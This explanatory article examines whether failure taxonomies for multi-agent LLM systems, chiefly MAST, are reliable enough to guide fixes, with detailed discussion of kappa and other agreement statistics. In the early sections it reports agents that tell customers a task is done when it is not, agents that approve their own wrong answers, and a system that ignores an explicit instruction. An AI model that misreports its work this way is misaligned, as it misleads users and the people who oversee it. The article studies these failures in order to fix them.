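# Are root-cause taxonomies for AI agent failures reliable enough to guide fixes?

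## What failure taxonomies for AI agents record

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps using software tools. It might search a database, run code or fill in a form, and the result of each action goes back into the model as input for the next one. Agents often fail, and a failure taxonomy is a fixed set of defined categories for sorting those failures. Researchers have published several of these taxonomies since 2025. Developers are meant to label their failed runs, count the labels, and work on the most common category. Whether this is a good use of engineering time depends on what the labels record and how reliable they are.

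### Why somebody has to read the run

Many of these systems are multi-agent systems, which split a task among agents that have different roles and send each other messages. ChatDev simulates a software company, with agents that design, write and test a program. HyperAgent has a central planner that assigns work to three specialised agents. An agent that directs the others is called an orchestrator, though some systems call it a supervisor or a planner.

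Each run leaves a trace, also called a transcript or trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The traces that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected from seven multi-agent systems for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* averaged more than 15,000 lines.

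Ordinary software tends to stop and print an error message when something goes wrong, but an agent usually continues. A language model will produce a fluent next message from almost any input, including a wrong or incomplete one, so later steps build on the mistake and the run ends normally with an answer that looks finished. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, though only the booking database can show whether the reservation exists.

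Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, tested a suite of twelve multi-agent systems and found that about 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system returned an incomplete answer or a wrong fact but its status did not mark the run as failed. Exceptions, the errors that software raises when an operation cannot proceed, made up 6.4%. Those experiments used mostly small, cheap models, but larger ones also fail silently. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 36% of them, the agent told the customer the job was done when it wasn't. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom support, where a simulated user could check the result independently.

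Tests do not reliably catch these cases either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a single personal-assistant system that had 4,286 automated tests. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, some of them after weeks. That percentage comes from one deployment and may not hold elsewhere, but anyone who has run agents will recognize the general situation. Failed runs seldom produce an error code that identifies the cause, so a label is usually somebody's judgement about a long transcript.

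### MAST

Many later researchers borrow MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues, or compare their own work with it. Cemri and colleagues built it using grounded theory, a qualitative method in which researchers derive categories from the data instead of fixing them beforehand. Six annotators with experience of agents examined more than 150 traces from five systems, whose tasks ranged from writing small programs to school mathematics and errands in everyday apps. They attached descriptive labels to passages, compared each new label with existing ones, and stopped when further traces yielded nothing new. Each annotator spent over 20 hours on this work.

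Three annotators then labelled small batches of traces independently and revised the definitions where they had disagreed, splitting some failure modes, merging others and deleting a few. They reported a final kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.88. They then gave the definitions and some worked examples to a language model, OpenAI's o1, which labelled the rest of a collection of just over 200 traces. The published frequencies therefore depend largely on the model's labels. By the time *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* appeared at the NeurIPS conference, the collection had grown to more than 1,600 annotated traces.

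The result is a list of 14 failure modes in three categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) defines a failure mode as a recurring way in which a run departs from its intended outcome. The shares below come from the April 2025 version. They are percentages of all failures that the annotators and the model recorded, so one run can contribute several failures.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
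|---|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | Disobey task specification | An agent does not follow the requirements of the task | 10.98% |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent does not keep to its assigned role | 0.50% |
| | Step repetition | An agent repeats steps needlessly | 17.14% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Earlier context drops out | 3.33% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise that the task is complete | 9.82% |
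| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The exchange unexpectedly starts over | 2.33% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on a wrong assumption | 11.65% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts off the task | 7.15% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something important | 1.66% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards a message | 0.17% |
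| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.98% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run stops too early | 7.82% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 6.82% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check passes a wrong result | 6.66% |

The entries are not all the same sort of thing. "Step repetition" describes behaviour that a reader can point to in the trace. "Information withholding" describes an omission, and presupposes that the agent had the information. The heading "specification issues" goes further still and asserts a cause, since Cemri and colleagues define the category as failures that originate in design decisions and in poor or ambiguous prompts. (Later work with MAST calls the category "system design issues".)

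### One failed login, four kinds of label

The MAST paper gives an example from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, in which a supervisor agent assigns work to agents that each operate one app. The supervisor tells the phone agent to log in with a password and an email address as the username. The phone agent looks up the app's documentation, which describes the username as "Your account phone_number", but tries the email address anyway. The app returns "Invalid credentials". The phone agent reports that the credentials are incorrect and asks for the right ones, without mentioning that the username should be a phone number. The supervisor does not ask what was wrong with the username, and the task fails after repeated failed logins.

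A label for this run could name any of four things.

The symptom is what an observer sees, which here is repeated failed logins and an unfinished task. This case also has an error message, but it is misleading because it points to the credentials in general when the problem is the format of one of them.

The failure mode is the pattern that the run belongs to. Cemri and colleagues file the phone-login run under "information withholding", which is reasonable. But the supervisor's silence also fits "fail to ask for clarification", and the repeated attempts fit "step repetition". A strict reader might add "reasoning-action mismatch", because the phone agent retrieved the right format and then used the wrong one. MAST lets an annotator mark several modes on one trace, so none of these readings excludes the others. The overlap becomes a problem when each run needs a single label. *Ask Your Advisor*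 (2026), which applies MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, gives each failed run any number of labels plus one exclusive "primary" mode. For the phone login, the choice of primary mode would decide whether the run counts towards one of the rarest modes in the table or the most common.

The place of a failure is the agent and step where it occurred, and researchers call finding it failure attribution. In this example, the place might be the supervisor's opening instruction, the phone agent's login attempt, or the phone agent's uninformative report on that attempt. Some taxonomies treat the place of a failure as its cause. *Aegis* (2025), which sorts 142 failed traces, defines a failure as the first unsuccessful subtask and uses this to identify the root cause. Under that rule, the root cause would probably be the login attempt, even though the supervisor supplied the wrong username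 a few steps earlier.

Several possible causes of the behaviour fit the trace. The app's documentation calls a field "username" although it takes a phone number. The phone agent's instructions may never have told it to report format requirements. Or the model may have made poor use of a line it had just retrieved. Each possible cause suggests a different change to the system, but the label "information withholding" fits all of them.

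Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that different root causes may produce similar surface behaviours. For "disobey task specification" they list four possible causes with different remedies: a flawed design of roles and workflow, a poor prompt from the user, a model that does not understand the instruction, and a model that understands it but does not comply. They also show how one might begin to distinguish these causes. They asked ChatDev for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a new word every day, and it produced a program with a small fixed list of words. The prompt might have been too vague, so they rewrote it to forbid a fixed list, but ChatDev produced one again. The second result counts against the prompt as the explanation. Finding this out took an experiment, because the failure had the same label both times.

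Failure modes also appear in successful runs, which makes it harder to treat them as causes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs. With Gemini-3-Flash as the model, step repetition appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so some repetition may just be how an agent explores. The difference was much larger for incorrect verification, which appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Even this is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks, because an agent that approves its own wrong answer has, almost by definition, verified incorrectly, and the original mistake may have happened much earlier.

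A taxonomy can keep the levels apart from the start. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) coded 385 faults from public repositories of agent software and recorded each one's type, symptom and root cause separately. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch between the data format one component produced and the format another expected. Shah and colleagues worked from bug reports and the code changes that resolved them, so they often had a record of the fix, which someone labeling a new trace does not have.

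### From counts to fixes

Cemri and colleagues present MAST as a debugging tool. A developer runs the automated annotator over many traces, gets a breakdown by failure mode, and focuses debugging on the most frequent modes. For HyperAgent, they suggest, these would be step repetition and incorrect verification. After making a change, the developer runs the annotator again to see which modes have become more or less frequent. OpenAI's *Trace grading* similarly says that labelled traces enable "targeted improvements". Together with IBM Research, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) later applied the approach to agents that diagnose outages in computer systems, and based their advice to developers on the counts. For example, they recommended requiring outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may mark a ticket as resolved, because agents so often approved their own wrong answers.

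The frequencies in the table are a poor guide to other systems because they describe particular designs running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models from 2024 and early 2025. "Ignored other agent's input" is the rarest mode in the table, at 0.17%, but one of the two dominant errors in *Ask Your Advisor*, presumably because a system built around advice offers many more chances to ignore it. The list of modes is also limited. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) randomly sampled 50 failures from its collection of problems reported on GitHub and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. Many such problems arise in building and maintaining the software around the agents, and Cemri and colleagues never claimed to cover everything. One alternative to a universal list is to generate a new taxonomy from each system's traces, as *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* does.

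Whichever list a developer uses, they still have to decide what to change once a failure is labeled, and "fixing" it can mean two different things. A repair makes one failed run succeed. For example, someone could replace the email address in the supervisor's message with the phone number and restart from that point, and the login would probably go through. A fix is a lasting change to the system that is meant to prevent a class of failures, such as an instruction that every app agent must report the input format whenever a login fails. The repair would not help with the next app that has an unusual username field. Its success also does little to show whether the right fix is to rewrite the documentation, change the phone agent's instructions or use a better model.

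A label can guide a fix if it meets four conditions:

1. Annotators agree on it. If one reader files the phone login under withholding and another under failure to ask, the ranking of modes depends on who did the reading.
2. It names a cause. "Step repetition" is a true description of the phone login, and a developer who acted on it might cap the number of attempts. The run would then end sooner, still without a login.
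3. There is one cause to name. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run precisely because several causes can interact. Ma and colleagues describe runs in which one agent kept returning the correct answer and another kept rejecting it until time ran out. It is hard to say which of the two a single label should blame.
4. Acting on it helps. Everyone might agree that the phone agent withheld the format, and be right, and the new instruction might still change nothing or break something that used to work. To find out, a developer has to run the changed system on tasks other than the one that failed.

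## How agreement between annotators is measured

The simplest way to compare two annotators is raw agreement, the share of cases they independently labeled the same way. If they check 100 traces for step repetition and reach the same verdict on 94, their raw agreement is 94%.

That figure means little by itself, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Two annotators who answer a yes/no question by tossing coins will match on about half the cases. With three equally likely labels, they would match on about a third, so a taxonomy with fewer categories tends to score higher by chance. Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) conclude that raw scores are not comparable across studies until they are corrected for chance.

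### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen published the best-known correction in 1960. It applies to two annotators:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, the raw agreement written as a proportion. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the proportion of cases on which the two annotators would match if each used every label at their own overall rate but ignored the traces. The numerator is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative for agreement below that rate.

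Suppose each annotator marks step repetition in 50 of the 100 traces, and both mark 47 of the same traces. Each marks 3 that the other does not, which leaves 47 that neither marks. They agree on 47 + 47 = 94 traces, so pₒ is 0.94. By chance, both would mark a given trace with probability 0.5 × 0.5, and both would leave it unmarked with the same probability, so pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88.

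Now suppose they check the same traces for information withholding, which is rarer. Each marks 5 traces, including 2 that both mark, so each again has 3 that the other did not mark. They agree on 94 traces: the 2 that both marked and the 92 that neither marked. But pₑ is now (0.05 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.905, so kappa is 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37.

### Why rare modes score low

For the rare mode, 92 of the 94 agreements are about traces that neither annotator marked. Such agreements are easy to reach by chance. Someone who marked five traces at random would still match a colleague on about 90 of the 100. Kappa therefore depends almost entirely on the few traces that at least one annotator marked. Artstein and Poesio show that for a rare label, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's marked cases that the other also marked, here 2 out of 5. Both annotators would report that 5%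 of runs involve withholding, and a developer could easily think they had found the same problem, but they agree on only two of the eight traces that either one marked.

Many researchers think kappa is too harsh in such cases. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, describes a comparison of human and automated inspection of biological samples in which raw agreement was 94.2% and kappa only 0.555, and asks how a laboratory director is supposed to tell from this whether there is a problem. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for one attribute on which its raters agreed in 13 of 14 cases and for another on which they agreed in all 14. (Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 unless everyone used a single label throughout, in which case the formula is 0 divided by 0. So the second zero must be a software convention.)

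*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets out a more basic objection from the statistician Kilem Gwet. He objects that the calculation of pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, treats every label as if the annotator had assigned it at random, when annotators assign most labels by reading the case. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike.

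The main alternatives keep the formula and change pₑ. Holley and Guilford's G sets it to 0.5 for any yes/no question. Gwet's AC1 sets it to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of cases that the annotators marked, so expected agreement falls as a failure mode gets rarer. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compares many such measures on a million possible tables of results, favours G and finds AC1 close to it. The next table applies all of them to the two examples and to a third in which one annotator marks five traces and the other marks none.

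| | Common mode | Rare mode | Rare mode, one annotator never marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark it | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Only one marks it | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Neither marks it | 47 | 92 | 95 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0 |
| G | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The last column gives a good reason not to simply replace kappa with AC1, since an annotator who cannot detect the mode at all still gets an AC1 of 0.95. AC1 reflects how often two verdicts on a random trace will coincide, but a developer wants to know whether the traces filed under a mode belong there. Artstein and Poesio defend kappa on these grounds. They argue that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is very common, the test is whether annotators agree on the rare one. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a related warning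 from Vach and Gerke that AC1 uses a different model of chance, so it is not a corrected estimate of the quantity kappa measures.

A low kappa can reveal a real problem behind high raw agreement. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, used language models to label whether a medical chatbot's answers advised the patient to seek lab tests or a specialist. Two of the models agreed on 97.58% of the answers but had a kappa of 0.000. Nearly all of their labels were "no", and they did not agree on the exceptions.

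Publishing several measures together helps, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) does with raw agreement, kappa and AC1. The three counts at the top of each column are even more helpful, because they show what kind of agreement there was.

### More than two annotators

Fleiss' kappa works for any number of annotators. Each trace is scored by the share of annotator pairs who agree. If two of three annotators mark a mode and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so the trace scores 1/3. The average over all traces is pₒ. The expected agreement is calculated from all the annotators' pooled labels instead of each person's own rates, and the rest of the formula is the same. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises an older measure, Scott's pi, and not Cohen's kappa. The difference is usually small. In one of Artstein and Poesio's two-annotator examples, pi is 0.341 and Cohen's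 kappa is 0.348. Some researchers instead average Cohen's kappa over every pair of annotators, which Artstein and Poesio consider second best.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For plain categories, alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa, but researchers can also use it when labels are missing and can choose how serious each kind of disagreement is. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) recommends it as the standard measure for these reasons. In the paper's example, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a candidate's chances, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. They supplied only 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Alpha was 0.76 when nearby ratings counted as partial agreement and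 0.48 when every mismatch counted equally. The ratings were the same both times, so an alpha is hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher defined disagreement.

### One number for fourteen modes

In MAST, a trace can have several labels, so annotators make fourteen yes/no decisions per trace. Different ways of combining these decisions into one agreement score can give very different results.

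One way is to calculate kappa for each mode and take the average. Twelve modes with a kappa of 0.97 and two with 0.34 average 0.88, which doesn't help a developer who plans to work on the two weak modes. Kappa can vary this widely in practice. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records, and Fleiss' kappa for individual items ranged from −0.006 to 1.000, though raw agreement never fell below 90%.

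Another way to combine the modes is to pool all the decisions into one table and compute a single kappa. For the common and rare modes in the worked example, the average of the two kappas is 0.62, but the pooled kappa is 0.85. Pooling also inflates the score when annotators know only which modes are common. If two people read none of the traces and each marks one mode in a random 90% of them and another in a random 10%, their agreement on each mode is what chance would give, so both kappas are 0. After pooling, they agree on 82% of decisions against an expected 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.64. Anyone who publishes a single kappa for a taxonomy should say how they combined the modes.

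A stricter method counts two annotators as agreeing on a trace only if they assign it exactly the same set of labels. If they agree on 94% of traces for each of the fourteen failure modes, and their disagreements are independent across modes, their full sets will match on only 42% of traces.

Other measures give partial credit. Suppose one annotator labels the failed phone login "information withholding" and another labels it both "information withholding" and "step repetition". They agree on 13 of 14 decisions, their sets of labels do not match, and the sets overlap by half. Alpha can use any of these three comparisons to define disagreement, but Artstein and Poesio warn that each definition produces a different alpha from the same labels. *Multi-Label Agreement* adds that expected agreement always depends on a model of how people would assign labels by chance. The right model for sets is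 not obvious, because a guesser might pick each mode separately or pick whole combinations that tend to occur together.

The choice of agreement measure should depend on how the labels will be used. A developer who wants to know whether withholding is becoming less common needs the kappa for the withholding label. Someone who uses all the labels on a run to decide how to repair it needs to know how often annotators would agree on the full set.

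### What five traces can show

To measure agreement on MAST, Cemri and colleagues drew five traces in each round. If two annotators both mark a failure mode in two traces, both leave it unmarked in two, and split on the fifth, raw agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.62. The usual standard error of kappa is √[pₒ(1 − pₒ) / (n(1 − pₑ)²)], where pₒ is raw agreement, pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, and n is the number of cases. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which here is from −0.06 to past 1, so the data are consistent with anything from chance agreement to perfect agreement. The formula is only approximate for samples this small, but McHugh also cautions against small samples and advises at least 30 comparisons. Even agreement on all five traces would not prove that the annotators agree reliably, because annotators who agree on just 55% of traces in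 the long run will match on all five about one time in twenty.

Fourteen modes on five traces make 70 decisions. If each annotator marks 14 of the 70 and they disagree on 4, the pooled kappa is 0.82, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.99. But that calculation assumes the 70 decisions are independent, and Hayes and Krippendorff list the independence of the units among the conditions that reliability data must meet. Decisions about the same trace are related. An annotator who misunderstands why the phone login failed may get withholding, clarification and repetition all wrong, and Cemri and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.63 between individual modes.

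Suppose all four disagreements came from one confusing trace. Kappa would have been 1 if the sample had contained no such trace, and 0.64 if it had contained two. When disagreements cluster like this, the effective sample size is much closer to 5 than to 70.

A small sample may contain no examples of a rare mode. If a mode occurs in one trace in twenty, a random sample of five will miss it 77% of the time, and the round then provides no evidence about whether annotators can recognise it. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-labelling program, gives 139 codings as the number needed to establish an alpha of at least 0.8 with four equally common categories. Krippendorff also recommends enough cases for each category to produce five agreements by chance. Taken literally, that means 20 traces for a mode that appears in half of them and 2,000 for a mode that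 appears in 5%. Researchers can use fewer if they select traces likely to contain the rare mode, but kappa will then usually be higher than on ordinary runs.

### The usual thresholds

Three conventions for interpreting kappa are in wide use, and they disagree.

| Score | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Fair | Too low | Minimal |
| 0.50 | Moderate | Too low | Weak |
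| 0.65 | Substantial | Too low | Moderate |
| 0.75 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only | Moderate |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Good | Strong |
| 0.95 | Almost perfect | Good | Almost perfect |

In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) divided levels of agreement into labelled ranges so that they could describe one worked example consistently. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients' records by how certain they were of multiple sclerosis. They chose the same category for fewer than half the patients in each city. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example.

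Krippendorff's cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.67 come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news reports. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 cut-off to a comment in a 1980 textbook that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is lower. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

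McHugh wrote for health care, where bad data can harm patients, and rejects any kappa below 0.60. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* grades its own results on both scales and calls McHugh's stricter. The caution is sensible, but part of the argument for it is weak. McHugh squares kappa to estimate how much of the data is accurate, by analogy with squaring a correlation coefficient, but kappa's definition does not make its square a share of correct labels. Liu and colleagues nonetheless cite McHugh in calling 0.60 an industry standard, and Cemri and colleagues cite McHugh for the view that anything above 0.8 is strong.

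No single cut-off could suit every study, because kappa varies with how common the labels are and the harm from a wrong label depends on how people use it. Reidsma and Carletta simulated annotators who made mistakes and trained a classifier on their labels. Random mistakes did little harm even at low kappas. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and its test scores looked better than they should have, in some cases even with kappa above 0.8. Similarly, an annotator who files every doubtful agent run under "step repetition" will inflate the count for that failure mode and push it up the ranking, and kappa alone doesn't show whether disagreements come from such a bias or from random mistakes. Reidsma and Carletta advise looking at which labels people confuse and in which direction.

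### Agreeing and being right

Agreement between annotators does not establish validity, which is whether their labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

Annotators can agree on a wrong diagnosis. Two annotators might reasonably blame the user's vague prompt for the mistake in ChatDev's Wordle program, and if they did the same for similar runs, their kappa would be high. But ChatDev made the same mistake with a clearer prompt, so their diagnosis would have been wrong, or at best incomplete. Adding annotators who shared it would have raised confidence in the diagnosis without making it more accurate.

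A strict rule can have the same effect. The rule in *Aegis* is to blame the first unsuccessful subtask. Annotators who follow it should agree easily about the phone login, but only because the rule already determines the answer.

When two annotators give opposite answers to a yes/no question that has a correct answer, one of them is wrong, so six disagreements in 100 traces mean at least six wrong answers. Both annotators could also be wrong on any of the 94 traces where they agree. McHugh interprets raw agreement as the percentage of data that are correct, which is true only if annotators never make the same mistake.

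Agreement between annotators is better evidence that their labels are correct when the annotators start from different views. Artstein and Poesio give the example of an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst, who seldom give the same advice. When they do, it deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. Annotators who built a taxonomy together are more likely to share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

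### Agreement after discussion

Annotators often settle disagreements by discussion. This can improve the labels, since one person may have noticed a line that the other missed, but agreement measured afterward mostly shows that the discussion succeeded. Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, say that labels settled by discussion or majority vote cannot be used to measure whether others could reproduce the result. Agreement should therefore be measured before any discussion. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, two annotators worked independently, and the published scores were calculated from their labels before they resolved the differences.

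Agreement is harder to judge when the annotators also revise the definitions. The three MAST annotators spent about ten hours resolving disagreements, then tested the revised definitions on five fresh traces. They were right to use fresh traces, because a score on the old ones would have been nearly meaningless. But the same three people did the labelling each time, and after hours of discussion they probably shared an understanding that went beyond the written definitions. Artstein and Poesio raise this concern about long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know the purpose of the research so well. A high score on fresh traces shows that these three could apply the taxonomy consistently. Testing whether a developer could do the same with only the written definitions would require new traces and annotators who took no part in the discussions.

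## How far human annotators agree on the type of failure

Cemri and colleagues measured agreement within the MAST team in three rounds, which they report in the April 2025 version of their paper. In the first round, three annotators independently labelled five traces and reached a kappa of only 0.24. After discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions, they scored 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The 0.88 in the paper's abstract is the average of those last two rounds.

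It's fair to leave the first round out of the average, because the team later changed the definitions used in that round. But a developer who starts using MAST today hasn't taken part in the discussions, and neither had the annotators in that round.

### What the MAST rounds establish

The jump from 0.24 to 0.92 could reflect clearer definitions or the shared understanding that the three annotators had built up. The published definitions still leave some questions open. For example, information withholding covers important information that an agent has and that could affect other agents' decisions. In the failed phone login, the phone agent had read that the username should be a phone number, but it may not have realised that this was the problem. The definition doesn't specify whether an agent must know that information matters to be withholding it, so a new annotator would have to guess.

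Cemri and colleagues have a reasonable counterargument. They used fresh traces in each round, and they ran an extra round on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems they had not used to build the taxonomy, with tasks from benchmarks they had not used for it either. Kappa in that round was 0.79, and they did not need to change any definitions. This may be the most informative of the four scores. The list had 18 modes in the first round and 17 in the next two, and apparently reached its published length of 14 only in time for the extra round. If so, 0.79 is the only score for MAST in its final form.

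The evidence is still thin. The traces in the three main rounds came from the roughly 150 that Cemri and colleagues had already studied, so an annotator may have read some of them before. The team reports that three people labelled 21 traces, which leaves only about six from the unseen systems. It also does not report recruiting new annotators for the extra round.

Nobody outside the MAST team seems to have published a study of how much people agree when they apply its 14 definitions. *Ask Your Advisor* applies MAST to more than 1,600 failures and reports 87.5% agreement on the primary mode, but this figure apparently comes from checking a language model's labels, not from comparing people's labels. *MASIF* (2026) reuses 1,048 of MAST's traces with a different set of categories. The closest substitute is a study whose categories derive from MAST.

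### Larger studies

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built SymFail, a dataset drawn from 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. They reduced MAST to four categories, keeping what they considered its most common patterns. Three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds practised on examples with reference labels, then independently marked every category that applied to a run and chose one as primary. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of annotators and Fleiss' kappa for all three.

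| Decision | MAST modes behind it | Pairwise agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | Disobey task specification | 94% | 0.70 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition; unaware of termination conditions | 79% | 0.37 |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Fail to ask for clarification; task derailment (extended to execution and context failures) | 86% | 0.72 |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | Reasoning-action mismatch | 88% | 0.69 |
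| Primary category | All of the above | 90% | 0.62 |
| Exact set of categories | All of the above | 65% | 0.57 |

The low score for repetition has a 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.44 across 536 runs, so sampling error can't explain it. All three annotators chose exactly the same set of categories for only 52% of runs, even though there were just four categories.

The score for the primary category is harder to interpret because at least one of the published figures is probably wrong. Agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.62 only if one category received at least 84% of the annotators' choices, but the largest category has 38% of the final labels. A fourth annotator settled those labels after reviewing each trace and the three earlier opinions, but did not overrule the others often enough to account for the difference. The scores for the four separate categories are consistent with the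 final counts.

The fourth annotator's changes also show how much the counts can depend on who does the labelling. The fourth annotator added 123 category labels that none of the other three had given, and 86 of them were for repeated or stalled progress. The agreement figures imply that the first three annotators marked that category in about 21% of runs on average, compared with 54% in the final labels. Depending on which labels a developer used, the problem would look modest or seem to affect most failures. The fourth annotator also removed 16 task-constraint labels that the other three had all agreed on. One person's judgement isn't necessarily better than three people's, but either the fourth annotator or all three of the others were wrong about those runs.

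*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* has a much longer list of 65 failure types. A pilot produced kappas of about 0.3 to 0.4, close to MAST's first round. The researchers attributed the low agreement to ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the finer types. They revised the codebook, then had a second annotator code 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from research papers. This annotator had trained on a separate set of cases and saw none of the earlier labels. Agreement with the original annotations on the type of failure was 0.65 for GitHub and 0.72 for the papers.

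This is a more demanding test than MAST's because it has far more cases and an annotator who worked blind. But the task was easier in that a language model had already split each GitHub report into single faults, and a person had checked the divisions, so the annotators did not have to find a failure in 15,000 lines. Many of the reports also included logs, discussion or a description of the fix.

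Medical experts reached similar agreement. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which agents act as specialists discussing a patient. Two clinical experts independently checked 360 logs for ten failure modes, such as giving a claim extra weight because of the role of the agent that made it. Their average kappa was 0.76.

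A separate panel of three experts judged 400 cases, 40 for each mode, and their agreement averaged 0.63. An automated auditor had flagged half of the cases for each mode, so the low score is unlikely to come from the rarity of the failures. Zhu and colleagues single out factual hallucination (0.72) and failure to use specialist knowledge (0.71) as modes with lower agreement, but both scores are above the panel's average. The other eight modes must have averaged about 0.61, so the panel agreed less on at least some of them than on these two.

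Among studies with larger samples, the highest agreement came from annotators who knew their codebook well. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) studies agents that diagnose faults in software made up of many small services. Once the codebook was stable, two of the paper's authors independently recoded all 154 runs in which an agent had blamed the wrong component. They assigned identical sets of codes to 144 runs (93.5%).

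The next table compares the designs. One study reports overlap instead of kappa. Overlap is the number of labels two annotators share, divided by the number of distinct labels they used between them.

| Study | Cases | Annotators | Relation to the authors | Categories | Labels per case | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, last two main rounds | 5 per round | 3 | Revised the definitions together | 17 | Several | κ 0.92 and 0.84 |
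| Cemri and colleagues, unseen systems | About 6 | 3 | Apparently the same team | 14 | Several | κ 0.79 |
| *Beyond Fault Localization* | 154 | 2 | Authors | Not comparable | Several | 93.5% identical sets |
| Zhu and colleagues, held-out logs | 360 | 2 | Described as independent | 10 | Several | κ 0.76 |
| Zhu and colleagues, expert panel | 400 | 3 | Described as independent | 10 | One yes/no question | κ 0.63 |
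| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, GitHub | 150 | 2 | Second annotator blind to earlier labels | 65 | One | κ 0.65 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, papers | 80 | 2 | Second annotator blind to earlier labels | 65 | One | κ 0.72 |
| Luan and colleagues | 536 | 3 | Trained on the authors' guidance | 4 | Several, one of them primary | κ 0.62 (primary), 0.57 (exact set) |
| *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | 200 | 3 | Not stated | 6 broad, at least 24 narrow | Several | Overlap 0.82 (broad), 0.73 (narrow) |

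These studies differ too much to rank the taxonomies by their agreement scores. Agreement was highest among annotators who had worked on the categories, while in the larger studies with other annotators, kappa is mostly between 0.57 and 0.76. Working on the categories together may explain the higher agreement, but the MAST samples were small, so their high scores could also be due to luck.

### Where annotators disagree

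MAST defines step repetition as *unnecessary* repetition, so annotators have to judge whether a retry was necessary. Luan and colleagues identify this as the main ambiguity in their categories. Under their rule, annotators mark repeated or stalled progress only if the agent repeats itself after the trace has established that its plan can't succeed. A first failure doesn't count, and neither does a justified retry or one that uses new information. If the agent has an unresolved problem but doesn't repeat itself, the run belongs under "unresolved runtime condition".

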